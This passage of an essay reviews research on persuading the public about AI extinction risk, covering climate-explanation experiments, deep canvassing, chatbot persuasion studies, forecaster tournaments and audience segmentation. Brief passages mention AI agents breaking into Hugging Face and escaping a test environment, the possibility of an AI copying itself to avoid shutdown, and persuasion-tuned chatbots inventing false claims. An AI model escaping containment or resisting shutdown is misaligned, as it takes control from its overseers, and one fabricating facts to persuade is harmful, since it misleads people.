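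The 80% is a round number chosen for illustration, and some steps are much harder to accept than others. The result also depends heavily on whether the same people reject every step.

| Who rejects each step | Accept all of three steps | Accept all of six steps |
|---|---|---|
| An unrelated 20% each time | 51% | 26% |
| The same 20% every time | 80% | 80% |
| A different 20% each time, as far as possible | 40% | 0% |

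A real audience is probably somewhere between the first two rows. Field found that objections tend to go together. Specialists who thought AI would remain a tool were also more likely to think that people could turn it off and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. Such a person who rejects the third step would probably have rejected the sixth anyway.

People also don't judge an argument only by whether they accept every step. Some may doubt a step and still think the danger serious enough for precautions, while others may find no fault with any step and still feel sure that one of them is wrong.

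A speaker gains by leaving out steps only if the listener already accepts them. Squeezing six claims into three sentences doesn't help, because each sentence then gives the listener more to reject. Wilson cites a 2023 Rethink Priorities survey in which 67% of American adults thought AI was at least moderately likely to become more intelligent than people, but 72% worried about AI little or not at all. Such listeners may need only a reminder of the fifth step, so the speaker can spend the time on the fourth.

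### Short versions that only an expert can follow

Some contributors to online AI risk forums have criticised their own side's simplified explanations. One complaint is that writers shorten the text but keep all the concepts. For example, they might summarise how developers train an AI in a single dense sentence. An expert would recognise the argument, but newcomers would learn almost nothing from it. They need as much background as before, and the shorter text has less room to provide it.

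Writers can also keep the wrong detail. A campaign poster was meant to explain the difference between narrow AI, which does one kind of task, and general AI, which does many. It showed a general AI inventing a chess program and using it as a tool. This confused a viewer because it made general AI look like a machine for building chess programs. The critic who reported this suggests imagining how listeners would summarise the argument afterwards, and what they would have to say to prove they had understood it. Even the critic's improved versions may have been too hard. A drama teacher who read them estimated that about 10 of the roughly 100 people they regularly dealt with would understand them in 20 seconds.

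Another contributor described coming to the subject as an outsider and first finding a thought experiment about an AI that turns everything into paperclips and the idea of an AI that rapidly makes itself more intelligent. The newcomer dismissed both as stupid without weighing the arguments. A different essay later changed their mind. It started from assumptions most people already hold: computers are fast, can store a great deal, and can out-plan people in games such as chess.

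This is one person's story, and the paperclips may have intrigued other readers. Still, the advice to build on existing assumptions matches Yudkowsky's and is easy to follow. But it creates a problem for a speaker whose own fear depends on the stranger ideas. If he believes in the danger mainly because he expects an AI to improve itself explosively, but argues from speed and memory, he is giving the audience reasons that are not really his own.

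### What explaining the greenhouse effect achieved

Explaining the mechanism has a better experimental record in climate communication than in AI. *Improving Americans' Modest Global Warming Knowledge in the Light of RTMD* (Ranney, Clark and colleagues, 2012) reports that 270 people surveyed knew little about how global warming works. In an experiment with 149 people, reading a 400-word text greatly improved their knowledge and made them more likely to accept that the climate is changing.

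Michael Ranney and Dav Clark followed this with seven experiments, published in 2016 as *Climate Change Conceptual Change*. They found that virtually no Americans could explain the basic mechanism of climate change. Between 2 and 45 minutes of teaching gave people a lasting improvement in understanding and raised acceptance of climate change among both liberals and conservatives. The increase among conservatives matters because people who reject a politically charged claim might be expected to resist an explanation of it. Taube et al. (2023) similarly note that teaching the mechanism would be of limited use if it worked only on environmentalists.

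*Addressing Global Warming Denialism* (Rotman, Weber and Perkins, 2020) compared an explanation of the greenhouse effect with information about the consequences of warming. In the first of three experiments, with 150 people recruited online, the explanation changed beliefs more. It had a larger effect on conservatives than on liberals in all three. The second and third experiments used videos and found effects on people's willingness to act sustainably and on real donations, and the change in belief lasted. This is encouraging for communicators, since most warnings about AI describe consequences.

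Statistics can also work without an explanation of the mechanism. In one of Ranney and Clark's experiments, reading seven well-chosen statistics increased people's acceptance of global warming. Understanding is only loosely related to belief. In a preliminary survey of 104 people, Rotman and colleagues found a correlation of 0.24 between how well someone understood the greenhouse effect and how firmly they believed in global warming, so understanding accounted for about 6% of the variation in belief (0.24² ≈ 0.06).

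Rotman and colleagues think the explanation works on conservatives because it has no obvious political meaning and relies on the greenhouse effect, which even people who doubt climate forecasts accept. Conservatives therefore find it hard to argue against. The first three steps of the argument about AI are fairly similar, since they describe how companies build and use their products. The fourth and fifth are easier to dispute, as the divisions among Field's specialists show. An explanation that informed people dispute will probably have a smaller effect.

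### Tests of warnings about AI

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares gave a public talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin raised counterarguments, including one about AI learning from human writing.

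Before and after the event, Kestin and Soares asked people how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power if its developers carried on largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and the researchers used the midpoints to calculate averages. They could match both sets of answers for 89 of the roughly 180 attendees. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, though 61% of people didn't change their answer.

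| Had heard about the subject before | People | Raised estimate | Unchanged | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

The people who knew least changed their estimates most, as one would expect if they had been missing steps in the argument. Of the 15 who had heard a little, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. This is unlikely to be luck, because if each of those nine had been equally likely to go up or down, there would have been a 1 in 512 chance (0.5⁹) of all nine going up. The drop among experts comes from two people, so it could easily be luck.

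Ruling out luck doesn't show that the argument caused the result. There was no control group, and people who have just heard a speaker make his case may feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll. The researchers asked about prior knowledge only after the event, when people who had just learned a lot might underestimate what they had known before. Soares was both the speaker and one of the two people measuring his success.

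The audience was very unlike Theusch. Its estimates started at about 50%, and 93% already agreed that extinction from AI should be a global priority. These people had also chosen to attend an evening event about a book with an alarming title. The event suggests that explanation can make interested people more worried, but it provides almost no evidence about people who distrust the subject. Those who had heard only a little about the subject beforehand also became more confident in their estimates by 0.8 on a five-point scale, a large gain for about an hour spent mostly listening to one advocate.

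An earlier set of studies involved people who were less alarmed to begin with. Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* describes ten online surveys, completed by April 2023, each with 50 American or Dutch adults. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, read an article or watched a video, and answered again. Their average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos raised it more than articles did.

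These tests didn't isolate the effect of explanation. Judging by their titles, the two English-language videos presented warnings from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, while one of the articles made the case in 500 words. The videos may have done better because of their format, the famous speakers or the content. There was again no control group, and the Observatory, which campaigns for public awareness of these risks, didn't measure how long the effect lasted.

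The surveys also asked people to list and rank possible causes of extinction. On average, 40% ranked AI higher, or named it for the first time, after the article or video. The Observatory counted anyone who moved AI up as a success and anyone who moved it down as showing no effect. Some people give slightly different answers when asked the same question twice, so this method would produce some successes even if the material had no effect.

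To find out which explanation works best, Wilson gave 100 Americans, 20 of them friends and family, one of four texts that took about three minutes to read: a summary of experts' concerns, an account of literal goals and instrumental convergence, an analogy for superintelligence, or a story in which people gradually lose control. Afterwards, 79% said the text had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks, and about 80% said it had made them more supportive of regulation.

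His claim that this is definitive proof that outreach can work is much too strong. He asked people whether the text had changed them, without measuring their concern before the reading. It is easy to say yes to such a question, particularly for friends. The loss-of-control story scored highest for added concern (1.88) and the text on instrumental convergence lowest (1.24). But if all four texts worked equally well, differences at least this large would still occur by chance about 18% of the time.

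If the low score for instrumental convergence is real, the way the text is written may explain it. It introduces rational agents, general intelligence, utility functions and convergent instrumental goals within a few hundred words, so it has the fault the forum critics describe. Wilson had found the same idea effective in conversation with people who said that a machine has no desires, but there he was answering an objection they had raised, and he could stop when they understood.

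Of these tests, only the one in Field's survey had a proper comparison text. He randomly assigned each specialist to one of four readings. Three were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that mentioned neither superhuman systems nor extinction. The specialists rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading. The warnings had no statistically significant effect.

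Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Still, the result is some evidence against Field's own theory that sceptical specialists may simply be unfamiliar with the arguments. He argues this because specialists who knew the field's terms were more worried. In his sample, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Among people who knew about scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

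That pattern could arise even if no explanation changed anyone's mind. People who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject, and some of the sample worked on AI safety for a living. When Field gave specialists an explanation to read, few changed their views. Reading one passage doesn't make someone familiar with a subject, but the result agrees with the Harvard event, where nobody who claimed expert knowledge became more worried. People who have already formed a detailed view are probably much harder to move than those who have never heard the argument, which is fairly good news for anyone addressing the public.

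None of the four tests compared a step-by-step explanation of a danger with a plain assertion of it, as Rotman and colleagues compared causes with consequences. Wilson came closest by comparing experts' concerns with his other texts, but the comparison was too small to be informative. The case for explaining how AI could escape control therefore still depends mostly on climate research.

### An explanation that calms people

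The FrameWorks Institute tested an explanation that seemed to have the opposite effect. The institute recommends defining AI as "a computer process that is used for identifying patterns in large amounts of data", and a longer version adds that AI isn't aware or conscious as humans are. In focus groups and interviews, people who had said that AI thinks for itself and could one day take over seemed reassured by the longer version and began to talk about AI as a technology that people can control.

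The evidence that this definition reduces fear of a takeover is qualitative. The FrameWorks Institute reports that 36 people took part in the focus groups and that researchers interviewed 50 people in each of two rounds. Its surveys were much larger, but they covered whether AI could become conscious or work without humans, not whether it could take over.

In a pilot survey, 250 people answered nine questions about AI, read one of five definitions and answered the questions again. Their understanding improved by the institute's standard, although only 21% said that it had changed. Every definition described AI as finding patterns or connections in data, so the pilot can't show whether a different kind of definition would have done as well. Later surveys included a control group. One tested two longer messages about the people who choose an AI's data, design it and use its results. Agreement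 that AI doesn't need humans was 4.4% lower than in the control group after one message and 6.2% lower after the other.

The people in the focus groups and interviews were reassured by something irrelevant to the danger, since none of the six steps requires an AI to be conscious. A system that only finds patterns and feels nothing can still take harmful actions that nobody intended. The definition also omits the fact that companies now use these systems to act, which matters most for the argument about loss of control.

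FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI*, a guide for campaigners published in August 2026, says that AI uses patterns "to make predictions or support decisions". It tells communicators not to describe AI as having its own intentions, and not to open with stories of a force beyond human control. The institute's definition of AI suits its aim of drawing attention to social bias, and the institute admits that the wording omits technical detail. But someone who had learned about AI only from this guide would struggle to understand how agents could break into Hugging Face.

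So an explanation can raise or lower concern depending on which mechanism the speaker chooses. Rotman and colleagues cite research in which people were asked to explain why a particular football team would win, and afterwards thought a win more likely. Explaining an outcome seems to make the alternatives harder to consider. Ranney and Clark also found that misleading statistics reduced people's acceptance of climate change and greatly lowered their confidence in what they knew. If an audience becomes more worried after hearing the six steps, or calmer after hearing the definition, that doesn't show which explanation is right.

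A short explanation can leave out details without misleading the reader. Washington State University's *Knowledge of greenhouse gas effect shifts public opinion on global warming* describes greenhouse gases as "absorbing energy from the sun and trapping warm air". In fact, most sunlight passes through these gases, and they absorb the heat that the ground gives off. A reader who learned this later would have no reason to change their mind about global warming. But someone reassured by the idea that AI only finds patterns might well change their mind on learning that companies let it send messages and spend money. Someone frightened by the claim that every advanced AI will fight to survive might well change their mind too, on learning that specialists disagree.

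A speaker can use both explanations, because the accurate parts of each are compatible. People decide to build these systems, choose what to train them on and give them access to the outside world. Once a system is running, it may do things that none of those people chose.

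## Answering a person's own objections in conversation

A writer can't tell which steps of an argument a given reader doubts, so he has to explain them all. If a reader has an 80% chance of accepting each of six steps, he will doubt 1.2 of them on average (6 × 0.2), and about four-fifths of an article that gives each step equal space will cover steps he already accepts. In a conversation, the speaker can ask what seems wrong and spend the time on that. He may also learn that the listener accepts the whole argument but cares more about something else.

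*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on political opinion with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. People who argued with a chatbot changed their opinions 41% more than people who read a 200-word message written by the same model. With another model the difference was 52%.

This advantage may have little to do with finding the step a person doubts. The conversations lasted seven turns on average, so people probably read many more arguments than fit in 200 words. The researchers told some chatbots in advance what the person thought and why, and this added less than one percentage point to the effect. The other chatbots could still reply to whatever the person typed, so the result doesn't show that answering people's objections is useless.

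### Deep canvassing

Campaigners have developed deep canvassing, a way of talking to strangers that relies more on questions and personal experience than on argument. A volunteer knocks on a door, asks for the voter's opinion on an issue and listens without judging. The two then talk about experiences from their own lives that relate to the issue.

Broockman and Kalla (2016), in *Durably reducing transphobia*, tested the method in Miami, where campaigners feared a backlash against a new law protecting transgender people from discrimination. In conversations lasting about ten minutes, 56 canvassers told voters that they might have to vote on the law, asked for their views and showed them a video with arguments on both sides. They then asked each voter to describe a time when other people had judged them for being different, and encouraged them to use that experience to understand a transgender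 person's. At the end they asked whether the conversation had changed the voter's mind.

The researchers had first recruited 1,825 voters for what looked like an unrelated series of opinion surveys. They randomly assigned half to a visit about transgender people and half to a visit about recycling, then compared the 501 people who came to the door. They gave the second group a recycling visit rather than no visit because people who answer the door may differ from people who don't.

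Voters who had the conversation about transgender people felt about 10 points warmer towards them on a "feeling thermometer", a scale that normally runs from 0 to 100. For comparison, Americans' feelings towards gay men and lesbians warmed by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. The difference in acceptance was still there three months later.

The visits seemed to make no difference to support for the law in the first two follow-up surveys. The researchers suspected that many people in the recycling group didn't know the word "transgender", which the canvassers had explained to the others. When they added a definition to the question, the people who had discussed the issue were 0.36 points more supportive than the recycling group on a scale from −3 to +3, and 0.30 points more supportive at three months. The statistical evidence for this effect is weaker than for the change in feelings, but it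 suggests that polls about "superintelligence" should define the term.

The journal *Science* retracted an earlier article about canvassing by the same Los Angeles organisation, so it matters that a new trial found a lasting effect. Broockman and Kalla admit they can't be certain which part of the conversation produced it. Broockman, who has since run more experiments with Kalla, believes the key is to do the opposite of condemning people who disagree.

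A canvasser could adapt deep canvassing to AI by asking Theusch about a time when a company's computer got something wrong about him and nobody would correct it. The memory might make loss of control easier to imagine, and he would hardly feel lectured. But it would give him no evidence that an AI could resist being switched off. Deep canvassing changed how people felt about a group of people, and someone can feel uneasy about AI without thinking it will kill anyone.

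### Looking for the crux

The other procedure is to look for the crux, the disagreement that a person's conclusion depends on. A speaker can do this in four steps.

1. Ask how likely the listener thinks the danger is, and for the main reason.
2. Ask whether they would worry more if that reason turned out to be wrong.
3. If they wouldn't, look for another reason. If they would, ask what they could see or learn that would change their mind about it.
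4. Answer the same questions about one's own view.

Suppose a listener says that someone can always pull the plug. The speaker can ask whether he would worry if an AI could prevent that. If he says no, because he thinks a war would kill everyone first, then explaining shutdown would have wasted time. If he says yes, the speaker can ask what would convince him that an AI might prevent it.

The fourth step keeps the exchange honest. A speaker who would still fear extinction even if every AI accepted being switched off shouldn't present shutdown as the main issue. Answering objections in conversation also gives the listener a chance to find the weak point in the speaker's reasoning, which an article never does.

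### Arguing with people who believe conspiracy theories

The best evidence that replying to someone's own reasons can work comes from believers in conspiracy theories, whom many psychologists considered almost impossible to persuade. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each described the theory and the evidence for it. The language model GPT-4 Turbo then argued against what they had written for three rounds, which took about eight minutes. A control group discussed an unrelated topic with the same model.

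On a scale from 0 ("definitely false") to 100 ("definitely true"), belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and by 12.3 points more in the second. When the researchers contacted the first group again after ten days and after two months, the effect hadn't faded.

Costello and colleagues think that earlier attempts failed because they were too general. Believers often know a great deal about their theory, and two people can believe the same one on different evidence, so a standard rebuttal doesn't address what convinced them. This is plausible, and the same argument would support using conversation to persuade people about AI risk. But the control group didn't read a standard rebuttal, so the experiment doesn't show that a tailored one works better.

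In the first experiment, 27% of those who argued with the model ended up below the midpoint of the belief scale, compared with 2% of the control group. Nearly three-quarters still leaned towards believing the theory, as the psychologist Robbie Sutton pointed out in Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*. He thinks the needs that drew people to the theory remain. The effect was smaller, about 6 points, among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world.

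### Facts and the people who present them

*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes a follow-up by some of the same researchers, in which people who thought the chatbot was a human expert also became less convinced of conspiracy theories after reading its arguments. This suggests that people weren't persuaded only because they regard a computer as an authority. In a separate study of elections, a chatbot became much less persuasive when the researchers stopped it from using facts.

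These results suggest that most of the effect comes from the content. However, people also tend to trust human experts, so trust may still matter even though the follow-up rules out special deference to machines.

A chatbot is less persuasive when people distrust it. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed, and saw a picture of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with one of that party's politicians. Their agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 0.86 points on a scale from 0 to 4, 28% less than the 1.20-point fall among people who saw no warning. The warned group also wrote more and argued back more,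 so they hadn't simply stopped listening.

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes experiments in which some people read a short general warning, which mentioned no political party, before a chatbot tried to change their views. It concludes that the warning gave them some protection.

Anyone who talks to the public about AI risk faces similar distrust, because many people suspect the warnings are marketing. If the economic result carries over, a suspicious listener will still respond to good evidence, but less than a trusting one would. Using an AI company's chatbot to make the case would be especially awkward, since the company has an interest in what people believe about AI.

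### More claims and less accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared eight instructions for the chatbots, including to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values, imitate deep canvassing, and provide facts and evidence. The instruction to provide facts worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a chatbot told only to be as persuasive as it could. Each additional factual claim was associated with an increase in persuasion of about 0.3 points.

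Imitating deep canvassing did worse than the plain instruction. We can infer little from this about human canvassers, who have real experiences to exchange with the person at the door.

The researchers checked 466,769 of the chatbots' claims. The methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate. David Rand, who worked on both this study and the one on conspiracy theories, suspects that a chatbot pushed for more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones and starts making things up. A campaign that used such a chatbot to warn about AI would probably persuade more people but also tell them more falsehoods.

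A later experiment weakens the case for the general advice to add more facts. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave four newer models the same instruction to use information and tested them with 12,988 people on immigration and the minimum wage. The instruction made no clear difference on average across the models, but it reduced GPT-4.1's persuasive effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points.

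Chatbots can read and write much faster than people, so a human speaker may not be as persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models and several groups of people argue for the same British policies by text. The effects below are relative to a friendly chat about something else.

| Persuader | Change in agreement |
|---|---|
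| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points |
| The best performers in a four-round persuasion contest | 7.2 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 points |

The AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points before the coaching and by 4.1 points after it. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length, sent at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its advantage therefore seems to come from how much it can write.

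Coaching led the debaters to make 1.6 more factual claims per conversation, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. At 0.3 points per claim, 1.6 more claims should add only about half a point, so this result doesn't contradict the earlier finding.

The result for ordinary people was the lowest, but it is perhaps the most useful for a campaign that relies on volunteers. With no training or preparation, they achieved more than half the effect of champion debaters. But the conversations were in writing, and the researchers paid participants to take part. Most people don't volunteer for such a conversation, and Rand notes that chatbots, too, can persuade only those who agree to talk to them.

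Trials of dialogues that answer a person's own objections about the risk of extinction from AI are hard to find, if any exist. There is more research on climate change, and DiGiuseppe and Robison cite Czarnek and co-authors (2025) as evidence that language models can bring people closer to the expert consensus. The model can appeal to that consensus when discussing climate change, but experts have no equivalent consensus on AI risk.

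### Forecasters who argued for months

The most thorough attempts to resolve disagreement about AI risk by discussion have had discouraging results. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation that studies prediction, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 "superforecasters" (people with an unusually good record of predicting near-term events) and 89 experts spent four months predicting various threats to humanity.

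The organisers rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was for the experts to contribute knowledge and the superforecasters skill at prediction, and for the two groups to converge, but they did not. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) says the most puzzling scientific question raised by the tournament is why people with an incentive to persuade one another exchanged millions of words without agreeing.

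In April and May 2023 the institute tried again, with AI as the only topic. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the institute recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, talked online and by video, and looked for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31 hours.

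At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. By the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%, so the concerned estimate was still more than 160 times the sceptical one. The gap in percentage points had narrowed by a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group had become less worried. Many participants said their estimates had changed for reasons unrelated to the arguments they had heard.

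### Why the forecasters still disagreed

The institute considered several explanations for the disagreement. Lack of effort was a poor one, given the hours the groups spent, and misunderstanding seemed unlikely because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. But the concerned group began its own summary by saying that survival requires many things to go right, and one reader of the results noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned position left this out. That point is close to the centre of the disagreement, so perhaps the groups understood each other slightly less well than the institute thought.

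Different expectations about the next few years explained little of the disagreement. The participants looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two groups closer. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that, for the median pair of participants, learning the answer would on average close about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap. It adds that people who disagree this much are unlikely to have a single question that would settle most of the dispute, because if they did, they would already disagree less.

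AI's near-term effects on the economy were not a strong crux either. This is more evidence that campaigners can't turn worry about jobs into worry about extinction just by talking about jobs, at least with well-informed sceptics.

The groups differed more about the long term. Both thought there was around a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

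The two groups reached these forecasts from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group expected a more intelligent AI to be as dangerous to people as people were to the large animals that died out when humans arrived. They were also more willing to trust arguments with many steps. The sceptics mostly doubted that such arguments could predict the future, but said they would change their minds if someone demonstrated dangerous behaviour in a real system.

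Readers of the results argued about what this distrust of long arguments meant. One pointed out that anyone who predicts a break with the past needs a theory to explain it, while a sceptic can simply say that nothing like it has ever happened. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with excellent forecasting records is a strong sign that this one isn't good enough. The reply is reasonable, but superforecasters earned those records on short-term questions, so they are much weaker evidence of good judgement about the year 2100.

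The study was small, and the institute had chosen people who disagreed strongly. Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, had also helped find the concerned participants. These facts limit how far the results apply to experts in general, but they don't explain why the participants changed their views so little after working so hard to understand each other.

### What kind of belief the sceptic holds

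Conspiracy believers and Miami voters changed their views after conversations of eight or ten minutes, but the forecasters barely changed theirs in eight weeks. One likely reason is that the conversations were about different kinds of belief.

| | Conspiracy theory | Attitude to a group of people | Forecast about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Costello and colleagues | Broockman and Kalla | Rosenberg and colleagues |
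| Time spent | About 8 minutes | About 10 minutes | 31 to 80 hours (medians) |
| Result | Belief down 12 to 17 points | Warmth up about 10 points | Sceptics up 0.02 points, concerned down 5 |
| What could settle the matter | Records of what happened | No fact alone; the person's own values and experience | Events that have not happened |

Nobody can show forecasters what AI will have done by 2100, so those who disagree about its risks can hear everything the other side knows and still weigh it differently. By contrast, someone who believes that a government staged an attack can learn that a particular document is a forgery, and a Miami voter can remember being judged unfairly and decide not to do the same to others.

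The studies differed in their participants as well as in the beliefs they tested. The forecasters had thought hard about prediction and argued with opponents who knew as much as they did. In the chatbot experiments, members of the public mostly heard one side of a political question from a chatbot with far more facts to hand, and they changed their opinions even though the factual record could not settle many of those questions. In one of the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, only 36% to 42% of the change remained after a month, whereas the change in belief about conspiracy theories lasted.

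An ordinary listener's estimate of AI risk would probably rise during a conversation with someone who argued only that the risk is serious, and might fall again after an equally skilful conversation with a sceptic. In the election study that Waldron describes, chatbots moved voters towards whichever candidate the researchers had assigned them to promote. A change in someone's forecast is therefore poor evidence that the new forecast is better.

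Doubt about extinction from AI most resembles the forecasters' disagreement, but some people also have facts wrong, which a speaker can correct in a few minutes, or have other priorities. When the doubt rests on a forecast, the speaker can give evidence and explain his reasons, but some well-informed people will probably remain unconvinced.

Asking such a person what would change their mind may be more useful than repeating the argument. The sceptical forecasters wanted to see dangerous behaviour in a real system, and the Hugging Face break-in is closer to that than any thought experiment. But they described an AI that could copy itself and avoid being shut down, which an escape from a test environment doesn't demonstrate. A speaker who admits this difference gives the sceptic a fair chance to say how much the incident should count.

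The two people may also need to agree on less than they think. Many of the institute's sceptics considered their own estimates worryingly high. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years was 30%, compared with 40% in the concerned group. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) noted this agreement. The agreement doesn't justify the same urgency, since someone who expects the danger in 2450 can reasonably prefer to wait. But a speaker could ask such a sceptic which precautions would be worth taking at the sceptic's own estimate, without first trying to raise that estimate.

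## Turning concern into action

A sceptic who agrees that some precaution is worth taking hasn't yet done anything to bring it about. Telling a pollster so takes seconds, but writing to a legislator may take an evening, and attending a protest may take most of a Saturday. AI already ranks fairly high among people's worries. GZERO Media (2026) reported a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries in which just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years. That figure doesn't show how many of them would write a letter or attend a protest.

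### Worry without a political remedy

In the focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, people worried about their jobs but often saw retraining as their own responsibility. If Theusch sees it that way, making him more afraid of driverless trucks may only persuade him to learn another trade.

Participants also talked a lot about respect and about being easy to replace. In a survey of five countries, 42% believed that AI developers don't have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% believed they do. Respondents tended to see technological change as something that happens to them. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people with little money or power see AI as another part of a system that already works against them. They infer this from two separate findings, that poorer respondents worried more about AI and that poorer people trust institutions less, so it is still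 a hypothesis. A grievance gives people a reason to protest, but those who think the system ignores people like them may expect it to ignore the protest too.

### Finding people who already act

A campaigner can also look for people who need less persuading. For the same survey, the Seismic Foundation questioned about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025. Respondents marked where they stood between two opposed statements, for 15 such pairs. The analysts then sorted the respondents into groups.

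1. They combined questions that people tended to answer alike into a few indices, so that five questions on one subject wouldn't count five times. Statisticians call this principal component analysis.
2. They fitted a model that treats each group as a cloud of people around a typical set of answers, and put each respondent in the group he or she most probably belonged to.
3. They chose the number of groups with the Bayesian information criterion:

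BIC = −2 log L + k log n

Here L measures how well the model fits the answers, k is the number of quantities the model has to estimate, and n is the number of respondents. Adding groups improves the fit even when the extra groups are meaningless, so the second term raises the score as groups are added. A lower score is better, and the analysts chose 20 groups.

Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) presents five of the 20 groups as closest to taking civic action on AI, and Trippenbach and colleagues concentrate on two of them. One is the "Tech-Positive Urbanites", estimated at 20.2 million people across the five countries. This group's members tend to be highly educated, follow the news closely and protest much more often than the average citizen. They use AI a lot and trust it more than most people do, but they are twice as likely as the average respondent to say that AI could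 soon do almost everything their job involves.

The "World Guardians", an estimated 31.2 million people, are generally richer, slightly older and socially progressive. They vote and sign petitions. They worry about future generations and about AI making decisions in war (57%) and politics (54%), and 60% think there is too little regulation of AI. They don't feel their own jobs are very vulnerable, which is further evidence that people can worry without a personal stake.

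The analysts picked these groups partly because their members vote, protest and sign petitions more than others, so the survey can't show that concern about AI makes people act. It identifies active people who also worry about AI, but nobody asked them to do anything about those worries. The sample for each group is also fairly small, averaging about 500 respondents, or 100 per country.

This is still useful advice for a campaign that needs volunteers quickly. It doesn't help much with the original question, because Theusch probably belongs to neither group. Someone who already goes to protests may only need to hear about another one, but Theusch said there was nothing he could do.

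### Fear, hope and whether regulation would work

Johanna, who posted her results on the Effective Altruism Forum under that name, tested whether the tone of a warning affects what people will support. For a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, she randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. Every article said that AI was advancing rapidly and could cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by getting out of control. The fear article dealt only with the risks. The hope article was more optimistic and described promising efforts to reduce the risks, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

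| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Perceived risk of existential catastrophe, scale 1–7 | Fear article raised it most, then the mixed article, then the hope article |
| Support for a federal agency to regulate AI | All three articles raised it. Hope scored highest, but the differences between articles were not significant |
| Support for a six-month pause on some AI development | Fear article raised it most |
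| Intention to learn more or start a conversation within six months | Fear and hope articles raised it slightly |

The fear article had its clearest effect at the ends of the risk scale. The share of its readers who called the risk "extremely low" was a third of the control group's, and 9% called it "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. If the four groups were equal in size, that is about 27 people compared with 6.

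Johanna also asked what readers had felt, how credible they found the article and how effective they thought regulation would be. People who felt more fear were more likely to support regulation. However, readers found the hope article more credible than the fear article, and those who read it thought regulation would be more effective. This may explain why the hope article produced at least as much support for an agency, even though it frightened people less. Many Americans doubt that government policy can ensure the proper use of AI, and an article that only describes the danger gives them no reason to think otherwise.

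Hope had the opposite effect on support for a pause. Someone who has just read that efforts to control the risk are going well has less reason to want one. Whether those efforts are promising is a question of fact, so a campaigner who changes the answer to suit the policy, writing hopeful articles to promote an agency and frightening ones to promote a pause, is misleading some readers.

There is stronger evidence that the articles had an effect than that credibility and efficacy explain it. Johanna randomly assigned the articles people read, but not their feelings or beliefs, so readers who already favoured regulation may have been more willing to say it would work. She also used only one article for each tone. A commenter from the Existential Risk Observatory pointed out that some other property of the articles could have caused the differences, and the hope article did differ in information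 as well as mood.

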